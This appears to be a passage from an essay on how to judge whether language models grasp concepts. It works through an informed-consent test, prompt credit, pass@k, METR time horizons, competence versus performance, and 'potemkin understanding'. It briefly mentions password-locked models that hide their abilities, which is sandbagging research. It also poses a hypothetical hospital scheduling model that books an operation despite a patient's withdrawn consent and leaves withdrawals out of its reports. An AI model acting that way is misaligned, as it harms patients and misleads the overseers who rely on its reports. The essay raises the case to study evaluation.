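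The fourth prompt contains five cases labeled correctly by someone who understands consent, so it gives some information about where the line falls, but not much. Five yes-or-no labels can distinguish at most 2⁵, or 32, rules, whereas there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to label the hundred test cases. Most of the narrowing must have come from somewhere else, such as the name of the category, the wording of the cases or what the model learned in training. This is a good reason to think the model contributed a lot. It may not have contributed the concept of consent, however, since a model that tends to rely on the most obvious feature could have used signatures to label the cases after seeing five examples.

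Shuffling the five labels would help show what they contributed. If the score stays at 96% when the labels are wrong, the model learned nothing about consent from them, and the examples probably helped by showing what kind of text to produce. If the score falls sharply, the model was using the labels, but it may have learned the distinction from the correct ones, or it may have already known the distinction and been confused by the shuffled ones.

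The rough test has a weakness when a program writes the prompt. The program can find a helpful checklist by trying thousands of variations and keeping those that score well, even if no part of it understands consent. But scoring the variations requires an answer key, which someone who understood consent had to write. For such prompts, evaluators should ask who supplied the information that guided the search.

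### Which system has the concept?

The statement "the model understands consent" may be ambiguous about which system it describes. Chen and colleagues distinguish four levels. A base system is a general technology, such as language models built on the transformer. A trained system is a particular model with its weights fixed. An embedded system is a trained system with access to resources while it works, including tools, the internet and instructions from a person. A distributed system is a trained system and its resources, or several trained systems, considered as one unit. The understanding in a distributed system need not belong to any single part.

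An embedded system and a distributed system can have the same parts, but we attribute understanding to one part of an embedded system and to the whole of a distributed one. Chen and colleagues illustrate the first with graduates who understand first-order logic when they have pencil and paper, where the understanding belongs to the graduates. For a distributed system, they ask whether the scientific community understands consciousness, which could be true even if no single scientist does. If a graduate could answer logic questions only with a logician on the telephone, it would be more natural to say that the pair understood logic.

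It seems sensible to choose between the two descriptions by asking whether the resource does the very thing the claim is about. In the consent test, a request to reason in steps resembles the pencil and paper, which don't do any logic, while a checklist of all the important distinctions resembles the logician, who does. Evaluators who supply the checklist should say that the model *and the checklist* sort cases well, or narrow the claim to say that the model can answer the checklist's questions about a case. Chen and colleagues recommend adjusting either the system or the target in this way until the claim matches the evidence.

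It is less obvious whether help supplies the concept when the model makes its own tools. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a setup called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together, because the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or scratch pad. That is a good reason not to compare the scores directly with people's, but a weaker reason to deny the model credit for understanding the patrols, since it wrote the code that predicted them.

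Chen and colleagues point out that a commercial product sold as one model may internally send different questions to different models. An outside tester may therefore not know which models, or how many, produced the 96%.

### Six rules for sorting a device

A model that uses a definition well has acquired something from it, even if it had nothing before. Wu's example about triggers and charges, when worked out in full, shows the difference between applying a criterion, acquiring one from a description and acquiring one from examples. Each device has or lacks a trigger, a gate, a shield and a charge, so there are sixteen combinations. One of six rules decides which devices belong to a category.

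Suppose a system starts with the rule "trigger and charge" and applies it correctly to all sixteen. Someone then changes the category and gives the system labelled devices, without stating the new rule. Wu uses six labelled devices to identify the rule, but three well-chosen ones are enough:

| Rule | Gate, shield and charge | Trigger and gate | Gate and charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger and charge | No | No | No |
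| Trigger or gate, and charge | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trigger and no shield | No | Yes | No |
| Trigger or gate, and no shield | No | Yes | Yes |
| Charge and no shield | No | No | Yes |
| At least two of trigger, gate and charge | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every row is different, so the three labels always identify the rule. If they are yes, no and yes, the rule must be "trigger or gate, and charge". A system can find this rule by crossing out the ones that don't fit, and can then sort the other thirteen devices without having seen their labels.

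A system with no procedure for eliminating rules would keep using "trigger and charge" whatever labels it received, and no question about the original rule would reveal this. Wu then lets this system adopt any of the six rules when someone states it in words. It then applies the new rule to every device, but it still can't learn a rule from labelled devices.

The consent prompts differ in the same way. Success with the definition shows that the model can acquire a criterion from a description. Success with the five labelled cases may show that it can acquire one from examples, if it didn't already have the criterion. If the clearer question is enough, the model can apply a criterion it had before the test, but the result doesn't show how it acquired that criterion.

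Wu's example is much simpler than consent. The learner starts with the four features that matter and a list of six rules that includes the right one, so it arguably selects a rule rather than forming one. Nobody has a complete list of the possible rules for consent, so a model that learns from a few cases must rely on its own sense of what might matter as well as on the examples.

Wu also distinguishes learning from examples from the skill of choosing which examples to ask for. Suppose two systems may each request sixteen labels. The first asks about each device once, while the second learns nothing because it asks sixteen times about the device with no features, which is outside the category under every rule. Games like those in ARC-AGI-3 require skill in choosing examples, because the player decides what to try next. The consent test doesn't require it, since the evaluators choose every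 case.

### Does fine-tuning reveal a concept or teach it?

If evaluators put a definition in the prompt, anyone can read what the model was given, but nobody can read the changes that fine-tuning makes to the weights in the same way. If a model's score on recognising informed consent rises from 55% to 96% after training on labelled cases, it might have learned the concept from those cases. Or it might have had the concept already and learned only that the evaluators wanted it applied.

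Some cases are clear. The password-locked models had their abilities before the researchers hid them, so the fine-tuning that brought them back revealed abilities the models already had. At the other extreme, Wu discusses a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained in 2023 to add numbers modulo 113, as if on a clock with 113 hours. Training on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers clearly taught the network a procedure that also worked on the rest. A large language model trained on consent cases is somewhere between the two. Its pretraining data probably includes thousands of pages about consent, so the training may reveal a concept it already has, but a large enough set of labelled cases could also teach it the concept from scratch.

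A small amount of training may teach a model a concept rather than reveal one it already had, because a quick learner can learn something new from very little, even a one-sentence definition. How much data counts as a little depends on the learner, so evaluators need something to compare the amount with.

Suppose researchers train a comparison model of the same size on text with every discussion of consent removed. Both models then receive the same twenty labelled cases. If the original model rises from 55% to 96% and the comparison model only from 52% to 61%, the twenty cases were not enough to teach the concept of consent, and the original must have brought something the comparison model lacked. If both reach 96%, the original might still have had the concept beforehand, but its improvement would no longer be evidence of that.

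Such a comparison model would be expensive and hard to get right. People write about consent without using the word, such as by saying that someone "gave permission" or "knew the risks and went ahead". A filter that removed all such passages might also remove a lot of ordinary medical and legal text, and the comparison model could then do badly for reasons unrelated to consent. The evaluators would need to check that both models learn a medical task that doesn't involve consent equally fast.

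An easier control uses the original model and an invented concept. The evaluators might call an agreement "tarvic" if the patient either heard the risks from a nurse or brought a relative, but not both. No model can have read about this concept. If one copy of the model needs two thousand labelled cases to sort tarvic agreements as well as another copy sorts consent after twenty, the original model had probably already learned something that helps it sort consent. The invented rule must be about as complicated as the real one, because otherwise the comparison will mostly measure how hard the invented rule is to learn.

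Evaluators could also train the model on a different task. If it learns to sort insurance claims in the same answer format, and its score on consent then rises from 55% to 96%, the training must have removed some obstacle, because it included no information about what counts as consent. Hofstätter and colleagues did something similar when they restored a hidden programming ability by training models only to stop refusing.

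A high score on new cases after training doesn't by itself show that the model already had the concept. In Wu's example, the labels of three devices determine the labels of thirteen others, so we would expect good results on unseen devices even if the training had taught the concept. New cases are more useful when the training gave no information about them. For example, a model might do badly on every kind of consent case at first, and then be trained only on cases about whether patients had heard the risks. If it then also recognises that consent lapses when a patient says "stop" halfway through a procedure, the training examples probably didn't teach it that. However, the training may have revealed a shortcut rather than the concept.

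### Concepts that people learn from others

It may seem unfair to deny that a model has a concept because it was given help, since people get help too. Hardly anyone works out the concept of informed consent alone. Medical students hear a definition in a lecture, discuss some cases and take an exam, and nobody concludes that only the lecturer has the concept. If people had only the concepts they discovered themselves, most would have very few. Wu also points out that most people learn concepts through language and instruction, without repeating the discoveries behind them, and can still understand and reason with them.

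This reply is right, and it limits what we can conclude from the credit question. A model may still have a concept after a definition or a training set has supplied it. Chen and colleagues note that some accounts of understanding also require a system to have acquired its model or ability in a certain way. Anyone who adds such a requirement will have trouble excluding instruction by other people without also excluding most human understanding.

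If fine-tuning supplied the concept, only the claim that the original model had it is wrong, just as it would be wrong to say that a student who learned about consent in a lecture understood it beforehand.

A definition in the prompt is still available during the test, so it may be less like a lecture than like notes a student takes into an exam. A student who uses notes may also understand the subject, but examiners would want to see what the student can do that isn't in the notes. Suppose the evaluators leave the word "freely" out of a definition of informed consent and include a case in which a patient agrees under threat. A model that points out the gap had more than the definition gave it. A model that labels the case "informed consent" may have had nothing more, or it may have followed its instructions despite recognizing the problem, so the evaluators should also ask it whether the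 definition is a good one.

The model will lose the definition when the conversation ends, but this also matters less than it might seem. Wu treats retention as a further achievement, and doesn't take later loss to show that the concept was never acquired. Someone with severe amnesia may learn a card game in the morning and forget it by evening, but they knew how to play at lunch. A model might similarly have the concept of informed consent for the length of a conversation. It would still score 55% if a hospital installed it without the definition.

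## How should lucky successes and occasional failures be weighed?

A model can get some answers right by luck, even when the prompt contains no checklist or definition. It can also have the concept of informed consent and still get some cases wrong.

### Guessing, and choosing among prompts

Suppose a test has 20 questions with four options each. Someone who guesses every answer will get five right on average, and ten or more only about 1.4% of the time. If a model gets ten right with the only prompt anyone tried, guessing is a poor explanation for its score.

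Suppose the evaluators try 50 prompts, and the model guesses under all of them. The chance that every prompt gets fewer than ten correct answers is 0.986⁵⁰, or about 50%. So about half the time, the evaluators will find a prompt that seems to have doubled the model's score. On 20 fresh questions, the same prompt would average five correct answers and have only a 1.4% chance of reaching ten. Evaluators therefore need to test whichever prompt they choose on fresh questions.

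This calculation treats the 50 sets of guesses as independent. Real prompts all go to the same model and tend to produce similar answers, so luck usually raises the best score less. Longer tests also reduce the effect of luck. On 200 four-choice questions, a guesser would get half right less than once in a trillion tries. The best of 50 guessers would still typically score about 32%, above the 25% expected from guessing.

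According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR likewise uses one set of tasks to choose the software around a model and another to score the model, with six runs per task.

### Three ways to score repeated attempts

Running a model several times on each question gives evaluators a choice of what to count. Let *p* be the model's chance of success on one attempt at a question, and suppose the attempts are independent. Then:

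- its average accuracy on that question, over many attempts, is *p*
- the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, which is called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ
- the chance that all *k* attempts succeed is *p*ᵏ

Measuring whether a model succeeds at least once can give a very different impression from measuring whether it succeeds every time. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (its pass@100). A model that is right 95% of the time has only about a 36% chance of being right 20 times in a row. Someone who saw only the 63% and the 36% might think the first model was better.

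The measures suit different uses. Average accuracy is what a user can expect from a single attempt. Pass@k is useful when someone can recognise a correct answer and discard the others, while repeated success matters more if they will rely on the model many times without checking.

The table shows how three invented models would do on the hundred consent cases with ten attempts at each case.

| Model | Average accuracy | Cases with at least one right answer | Cases with ten right answers |
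|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Has a 96% chance of being right on every case | 96% | Almost 100% | 66% |
| Always right on 96 cases and always wrong on four | 96% | 96% | 96% |

By pass@10, the coin-flipper beats the third model, which gets 96 cases right every time and the other four wrong every time. Average accuracy corrects this, but it can't distinguish the third model from the second, which makes occasional errors on any of the cases. Evaluators who ran each case only once would probably score both at about 96%.

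Real models tend to be consistent on some tasks and inconsistent on others. METR looked at tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, succeeded in all six runs on about a third of them, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Six runs are too few to show that a model always succeeds or always fails at a task. A model with an 80% chance of success would succeed in all six about 26% of the time.

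Evaluators need to compare pass@k with what guessing would achieve, because guesses can succeed even when a task isn't multiple choice. Suppose a haiku must have lines of five, seven and five syllables. A model that doesn't know this writes three short lines, and each has a one-in-five chance of being the right length. One poem in 125 will be correct by accident, so a hundred poems have a 55% chance of including at least one correct haiku. The evaluators could then ask the model which of its poems are haiku, since someone who knew the rule could pick them out.

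Nobody writes a long, correct mathematical proof by accident. If a model manages it once in a hundred attempts, something about the model must explain the success, even if it is only the memory of a similar proof. So the harder a rare success would be to achieve without the relevant ability, the better evidence it is of that ability. But one correct proof still doesn't show that the model could tell it from the 99 failed attempts.

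### How reliable does a capable model have to be?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, propose defining capability by success rate. Under their definition, a model is capable of solving a problem if it succeeds on at least 12.5% of attempts, and incapable if it succeeds on fewer than about 2.3%. Rates in between indicate a transitional state.

Both numbers come from how many attempts someone might make. At a success rate of 12.5%, a user who generates eight answers will get one correct answer on average, and none about a third of the time. The lower figure is 3/128. If 128 attempts all fail, one can be about 95% confident that the true success rate is below that.

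Wang and colleagues studied whether a common kind of training, which rewards a model for answers that a program can check, creates new capabilities or only brings out old ones. They trained small models on single steps in invented systems of algebra, such as combining two moves along a line when a cipher disguises the distances. They then tested the models on problems with two to five steps. Before training, the models had failed many problems in all 128 attempts. Training lifted 22.6% of these above the 12.5% threshold, and the average success rate on those was about 60%.

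One explanation for how training turns an "incapable" model into a "capable" one is that success rates multiply across steps. If a model gets each of a problem's five steps right 30% of the time, it will get all five right only about 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). If training raises each step to 70%, the success rate for the whole problem rises to about 17%. The model has become more reliable at steps it could already sometimes do. So a model can fail a long task 128 times in a row and still have some grasp of every concept in it.

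The threshold doesn't work for every kind of test. Someone guessing on four-choice questions succeeds 25% of the time, and someone flipping a coin on the consent test succeeds 50% of the time, so both would count as capable. Guessing hardly matters for Wang and colleagues' problems, which have open-ended answers, but a threshold for the consent test would have to be well above 50%.

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, depends heavily on the chosen success threshold. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts that a model will succeed with a given probability. METR estimates it by fitting a curve relating the model's success rate to task length. For GPT-5, the time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success. At 80%, it was only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. Both figures describe the same model on the same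 tasks, so neither is more correct.

METR uses 50% mainly because it is the easiest level to estimate well. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) says some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. But measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks for each range of lengths, and the tasks would have to be almost free of mistakes. If 2% of them were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model would seem to have a 99% horizon of zero. Even the 80% horizon isn't fully independent of the 50% one, because both come from the same curve, which has only two adjustable numbers. If a model improves on very hard tasks, the curve's slope can change in a way that lowers its 80% horizon.

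One could use human reliability as the threshold. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* looks for the longest tasks on which a model is still more reliable than the people METR hired. By this measure, horizons were doubling every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months at a fixed 50% threshold. However, the result depends heavily on how well the people did. The horizon in the title of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* is more than 800,000 years, but Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would be 35.9 minutes if properly motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks.

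Estimates can be rough even when the threshold is fixed. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's data in 2025 included just 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range in which the best models were then improving. A model that completed seven of the 14 might have a true success rate from about 27% to 73%. METR has since added tasks, but models have also improved. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November the capabilities relevant to AI research and development were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

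A hospital can choose a threshold by asking how much harm a mistake would do, but there doesn't seem to be a similar way to choose one for possessing a concept. Someone who knows exactly what a prime number is may still think that 221 is prime, because it takes effort to notice that it is 13 times 17. On a test full of such numbers, they might do little better than chance. Someone who thinks "prime" means "odd" would get every answer right on a test that contained only 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The reasons for a thinker's mistakes matter more than the number of them.

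### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence and performance is useful for weighing a model's successes and failures. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define both terms without assuming that a model knows anything. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. For example, a student might do well in an exam without competence by cheating, or do badly despite being competent because they panic.

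Millière and Rathkopf complain that people who study language models usually apply the distinction between performance and competence in only one direction. These researchers accept that a model may score well without being competent, but they less readily accept that a competent model may score badly. Linguists have also used the distinction to argue that they have nothing to learn from language models. In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) considers that conclusion premature.

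Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of auxiliary factor that can make a competent model perform badly.

The first is an extra demand in the task. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested whether models are sensitive to grammatical rules such as subject-verb agreement. One method was to show a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which was better. The other was to compare the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences, which often gave better results. Asking the model also requires it to comment on grammar, which is a separate skill from following it.

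A model may also have too little opportunity to process a question before it answers, which Millière and Rathkopf call a test-time computational bottleneck. They discuss an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing as many times as researchers allow. In one test, someone putting glow sticks into jars had to get larger jars because something was too big, and the model had to say what was too big. It favoured "jars" after a few repetitions but "glow sticks" after more, although the researchers had given it no further information.

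The third kind is interference between processes inside the network. For example, the small network that learned to add as if on a clock formed a general procedure for addition during training, while it still had answers it had memorised earlier. Until further training removed those answers, they interfered with the procedure, and the network scored badly on new sums.

Any of these could explain the 55% score on the consent test. Interference is the hardest to assess, because a habit of approving anything with a signature might be interfering with the model's grasp of consent, or the model might have only the habit and no grasp of consent.

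Millière and Rathkopf identify extra demands by asking whether the cause of a failure belongs to the parts of the system that explain its successes. If the model normally gets cases right by working out what the patient understood, then the signature habit interferes with that ability. But if the habit also produces most of the model's correct answers, its successes and failures have the same cause, and we would have no reason to suppose that it had a hidden competence.

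### When does a failure count against a concept?

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine a common argument from failure, which they call the robustness strategy. It goes roughly like this:

1. If a model has a certain capacity, it should do well on every kind of task for which that capacity is enough.
2. The model fails at one of these tasks.
3. So the capacity is no longer the best explanation of the model's successes, and we should be less confident that the model has it.

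Grzankowski and colleagues accept that this can be good reasoning. If a student does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, she has probably memorised the tutor's questions. But they point out that the argument is an inference to the best explanation, so we can conclude that the capacity is missing only if no equally good explanation of the failure leaves the capacity intact.

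Language models used to have difficulty counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", an example that Grzankowski and colleagues discuss. A model might receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so it has no direct access to the letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a problem with perception. Someone who can count may still miscount the people in a blurred photograph.

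A failure doesn't establish that a capacity is missing when another explanation is just as good, but it can still be evidence. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has the concept of consent, and the model then fails a test with an awkward format. She estimates that a model with the concept would fail this test 20% of the time because of the format, and that a model without the concept would fail 60% of the time. Her confidence that the model has the concept should drop to 25%. The format is a reasonable explanation, but the failure would provide no evidence only if a model with the concept were just as likely to fail as one without it.

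Grzankowski and colleagues also raise the "specificity problem". People usually feel uncomfortable when they meet evidence against their beliefs. This discomfort could be part of what a belief is, so that a system without it has no beliefs, or it could merely tend to accompany beliefs in humans. Similarly, a failure counts against having a concept only if success at that task is part of having the concept, or a reliable sign of it. For example, whether a model needs to explain its verdicts about consent to have the concept depends on which account of concepts one accepts.

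### Scattered slips and systematic errors

In the consent test, the model gets four cases wrong with the best prompt. Suppose ten of the hundred cases involve a sedated patient, and all four errors are among those ten. If the errors had fallen at random, the chance of this would be about one in 19,000. The model is much more likely to have trouble with sedation. Since sedation can invalidate consent, the model seems to be drawing the boundary of consent in the wrong place.

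An evaluator who looks for patterns after seeing the errors has to be careful, for the same reason as one who tries 50 prompts. If the model made only two errors, the chance that both fall in a particular group of ten cases is about 0.9%. But the evaluator could group the cases in many ways, such as by the patient's age, the type of operation or the presence of a relative. With 50 independent groups of this size, the chance that at least one contains both errors is more than a third.

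The evaluators could again use fresh cases, this time by writing ten about sedation. If the model slips 4% of the time whatever the kind of case, it will probably get all ten right, and it will get four or more wrong less than once in 2,000 such tests. They could also run each of the original errors several times. A slip should usually disappear when the model tries again, whereas a model that follows a mistaken rule should keep giving the same wrong answer.

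Systematic errors can also show what the model is doing instead of applying the concept. If it accepts consent from every sedated patient who signed and rejects it from every alert patient who agreed aloud, it is probably sorting by signatures. Scattered errors don't point to another rule, so they are much weaker evidence that the model lacks the concept, though they are still a reason not to rely on it without supervision.

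However, a systematic error doesn't always mean that a model lacks the concept. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) discuss a failure called the reversal curse. A model that can name a celebrity's parent often can't name the celebrity when given the parent's name. But models reverse such facts without difficulty when the facts are in the prompt, so the problem seems to lie in how training stores facts, not in the model's grasp of the concept of a parent.

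Another of their examples is harder to excuse. Researchers asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to decode sentences written in a simple code. It succeeded 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. The decoding rule is the same in both cases, so the model wasn't relying on the rule alone. Still, guessing alone couldn't produce a whole unlikely sentence 13% of the time, which suggests that the model was partly using the rule. Reasoning models do much better at such tasks, although the likelihood of the answer still affects their accuracy.

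People are also affected by what they expect to read. Van Duijn and colleagues mention how easily we overlook a typo in a predictable sentence, though they think GPT-4's gap is much too large for a system with a robust understanding of the task. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that many people, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, answer "two", although they know it was Noah's ark. Smaller and older language models often made the same mistake.

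Models have also had trouble with a changed version of an old riddle. In the original, a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon then says that the injured boy is "my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models still gave this answer when the riddle stated that the *mother* had died. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that the cause is similar to that of the Moses mistake, in that the question is so close to a familiar one that models give the familiar answer.

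This comparison should stop us from holding models to a standard that people fail. If we don't say that someone who answers "two" lacks the concept of Noah, we shouldn't say the equivalent about a model because of one such mistake. But a model may make a similar mistake for a different reason. When someone points out that the question was about Moses, most people immediately see their mistake and are more careful with the next such question. An evaluator can check whether a model does the same, or whether it apologises and then repeats the error with another familiar story.

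Evaluators often treat people more generously than models. METR estimates how long a task takes from successful human attempts, and has left out the failed ones because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. Excusing human failures by appeal to auxiliary factors may be reasonable, but it affects the results. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for the failed attempts raises models' time horizons by 28–47% but hardly changes how fast they are growing.

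### Having a concept and not acting on it

To find out whether an animal recognises itself, psychologists put a mark on its body and place it in front of a mirror. The animal passes if it tries to remove the mark. Millière and Rathkopf point out that an animal might fail because it has no interest in removing the mark, in which case its failure would not be evidence of whether it recognises itself.

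A surgeon who operates on a patient who has refused may likewise understand consent perfectly well. If he forges signatures only for patients who didn't agree, the forgeries are good evidence that he has the concept, because without it he wouldn't know which signatures to forge.

We can draw a similar distinction for a model without assuming that it wants anything. Training makes some outputs more likely than others, so a model might detect that consent is missing and carry on regardless. Suppose a hospital uses a model to schedule operations, and it books one for a patient who has withdrawn consent. There are at least three possible explanations:

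- The model can't tell that the patient's message amounts to a withdrawal.
- It could tell if someone asked, but nothing in the scheduling task led it to consider the matter.
- It detected the withdrawal, and its training or instructions favoured filling the slot anyway.

Only the first explanation suggests that the model lacks the concept. The evaluators could test that explanation by showing the patient's messages to a fresh copy of the model, with no operation to schedule, and asking whether the patient still consents. If the copy correctly answers no in many varied cases, the first explanation is probably wrong.

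To separate the other two, the evaluators need to look at how the model behaves while scheduling. They could tell it that an empty slot does the hospital no harm. If it then stops booking patients who have withdrawn, its earlier choices probably depended on both the withdrawal and the pressure to fill slots. If the model's reports to the hospital were complete except when a patient had withdrawn, those omissions, like the surgeon's forgeries, would also be hard to explain unless the model was keeping track of consent.

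Some philosophers think that motivation is part of having certain concepts. On their view, a person who sincerely judges that an act is wrong must be at least slightly inclined not to do it, so complete indifference would suggest that the person doesn't have the concept of wrongness. This is less plausible for informed consent, because a lawyer can establish that a patient didn't consent without caring about it.

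Best elicitation tries to remove differences in motivation, for example by training a model to stop refusing. This makes the result better evidence of what the model grasps, but less useful for predicting what it will do. The hospital couldn't infer from the 96% score whether its scheduling model will respect a withdrawal when there is a slot to fill.

### Can auxiliary factors excuse any failure?

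If a model fails a test, people who claim it has the concept can always say that the question was ambiguous, the format was awkward, the model had no room to reason, or something else interfered. If one excuse turns out to be wrong, they can try another. No experiment could then show that their claim was false. Successes would also add little support, since they would have believed the claim anyway.

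Sceptics can make the same mistake in reverse. If they attribute every success to a shortcut without saying what the shortcut is, no test could refute their view.

These explanations become testable when people specify a factor and what should happen without it. For example, in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, Li, Yuan and Xu (2026) continued training a model on more text, and it improved on nearly every benchmark. But its score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, fell from about 47 to 25.14, so it appeared to have become worse at reasoning.

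Li and colleagues read the answers and found that the model often gave the right one and then kept writing. They traced this to the training process, which had stopped teaching the model when to end a reply. After they restored only this part of the training, the score rose from 25 to 66.44, higher than before the extra training began. If it hadn't risen, their explanation would have been wrong. They hadn't changed the training text, so the improvement can't have come from new material about reasoning.

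Li and colleagues didn't excuse the model's failure on problems from the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model found no correct answers in 128 attempts per problem, so more attempts were unlikely to help. They found that it was weak at particular combinations of operations, such as keeping track of constraints while considering boundary cases. After they added training examples with these combinations, the model solved 26.67% of the problems at least once in 128 attempts. The best explanation of the original failure is that the model lacked something it needed. Since the same procedure led to opposite conclusions in the two cases, it doesn't excuse every failure.

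Some disputes about auxiliary factors are harder to settle. Researchers found that language models could solve puzzles about patterns in strings of letters, but did worse when the puzzles used a scrambled alphabet. Critics concluded that the models have no general ability to reason by analogy. Defenders replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which language models did badly without tools. If the defenders are right, a model should solve the scrambled puzzles when given a program that does the counting, and without one it should also fail at counting tasks that involve no analogy.

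Millière and Rathkopf think the most direct way to check whether an auxiliary factor is responsible is to look inside the model. Evaluators who can't do this can still learn a good deal from two behavioural tests. Suppose someone blames the 55% score on the answer format in the plain prompt. If she is right, the score should rise when the evaluators change the format without adding anything about consent. The model should also do badly in the old format on a task it can plainly do, such as sorting the same hundred patients into adults and children. If it sorts them almost perfectly, the format isn't to blame. She must then propose another testable factor or accept that the failure counts against the model.

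## Can a model explain a concept that it cannot apply?

The consent test only asks a model to sort cases. An examiner checking whether a medical student understood informed consent would probably also ask for a definition, and a clear, correct one would count for a lot. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that a correct definition from a language model should count for much less. They found that models often defined a concept correctly and then misapplied it. They call this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, which were elaborate façades.

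### Why a short exam works for people

A teacher can find out whether a student knows what a haiku is without checking the student's verdict on every possible poem, because people misunderstand haiku in only a few ways and a few questions will rule those out. For example, a student who thinks the syllable pattern is 5-8-5 will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single attempt exposes the mistake.

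Mancoridis and colleagues turn this into a formal argument. Let *X* be the set of all pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function *f* that labels each piece of text 1 (valid use of the concept) or 0 (invalid use). One interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. *H* is the set of interpretations that people might have, and *L* is the set that language models might have.

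1. A keystone is a minimal set *S* of texts such that anyone whose interpretation is in *H*, and who agrees with *f*\* about everything in *S*, has the interpretation *f*\*.
2. So a person who gets everything in *S* right understands the concept.
3. The same inference works for models if *L* = *H*.
4. If a model gets everything in *S* right and its interpretation still differs from *f*\*, it has potemkin understanding, and *S* is not a valid test for models.

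Suppose people hold only three views about haiku: that the pattern is 5-7-5, that it is 5-8-5, or that any three short lines will do. A single poem with lines of five, eight and five syllables is a keystone, because only people with the first view will reject it. But a model might hold a fourth view, that a haiku follows the 5-7-5 pattern and never mentions the sea. It would reject the same poem and pass the exam, but it would also reject valid haiku that mention the sea.

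Step 3 is slightly stronger than necessary, since the argument would still work if every interpretation in *L* were also in *H*. There is little reason to expect even that. Definitions of well-known concepts appear often in training text, so a model may be able to produce a definition much more easily than it can use it.

The argument also assumes that a model has only one interpretation of a concept. The model in the consent test sorts the same cases differently under two prompts, so an evaluator has to decide which prompt to judge it by before asking whether the model's interpretation is *f*\*.

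### Definitions and three ways of using them

Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts: twelve literary techniques (such as haiku and slant rhyme), nine ideas from game theory, and eleven psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The researchers marked the definitions themselves and judged 94.2% of them correct.

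When a model had defined a concept correctly, they counted how often it went wrong on three other tasks:

| Task | What the model had to do | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying | Say whether an example is an instance of the concept | About 27% |
| Generating | Write an example that also meets some extra conditions | 40% |
| Editing | Change an example so that it becomes an instance, or stops being one | 40% |

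The published rate for classifying, 0.55, is twice the actual error rate, because the researchers doubled errors on yes-or-no questions so that a rate of 1 would mean guessing. They didn't double the rates for the other two tasks.

Requiring several correct classifications as well as a correct definition before crediting a model with a concept only modestly improved predictions of whether it would get ten further questions right. But getting all ten right is a demanding standard, even for a model that makes only occasional mistakes.

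### A word to rhyme with "out"

Mancoridis and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, and it correctly said that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. They then gave it a four-line poem with the last word of the third line missing. The word had to rhyme with "out", which ended the first line, but GPT-4o chose "soft". When they asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it seemed to recognise that the words don't rhyme. The researchers say that no human would give this combination of answers.

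Tokenization, which makes it hard for models to count the letters in "strawberry", probably doesn't explain the mistake, because a model that couldn't tell how the words sound should have had trouble with the last question too. GPT-4o may have gone wrong because it had to commit to a word without trying any out. "Soft" has much the same vowel as "frost" and "lost", so the model may have matched it to the neighbouring lines. If so, a scaffold that had the model check its word and try again would probably have fixed the poem.

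The researchers also tested for this sort of disagreement directly. Nine models each wrote five examples and five non-examples of every concept, then judged in a separate query whether each was an example of the concept. Overall, the models contradicted themselves 11% of the time. (The published figure is again twice this rate.) The rate was 32% for GPT-4o and 1.5% for o3-mini, a reasoning model. On game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's verdicts matched its own examples no better than chance.

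Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models contain conflicting representations of the same idea. That may be true of some models, but the test can't distinguish conflicting representations from an error that the model later detects. A poet can miscount the syllables in a haiku and spot the mistake later without having two concepts of a haiku.

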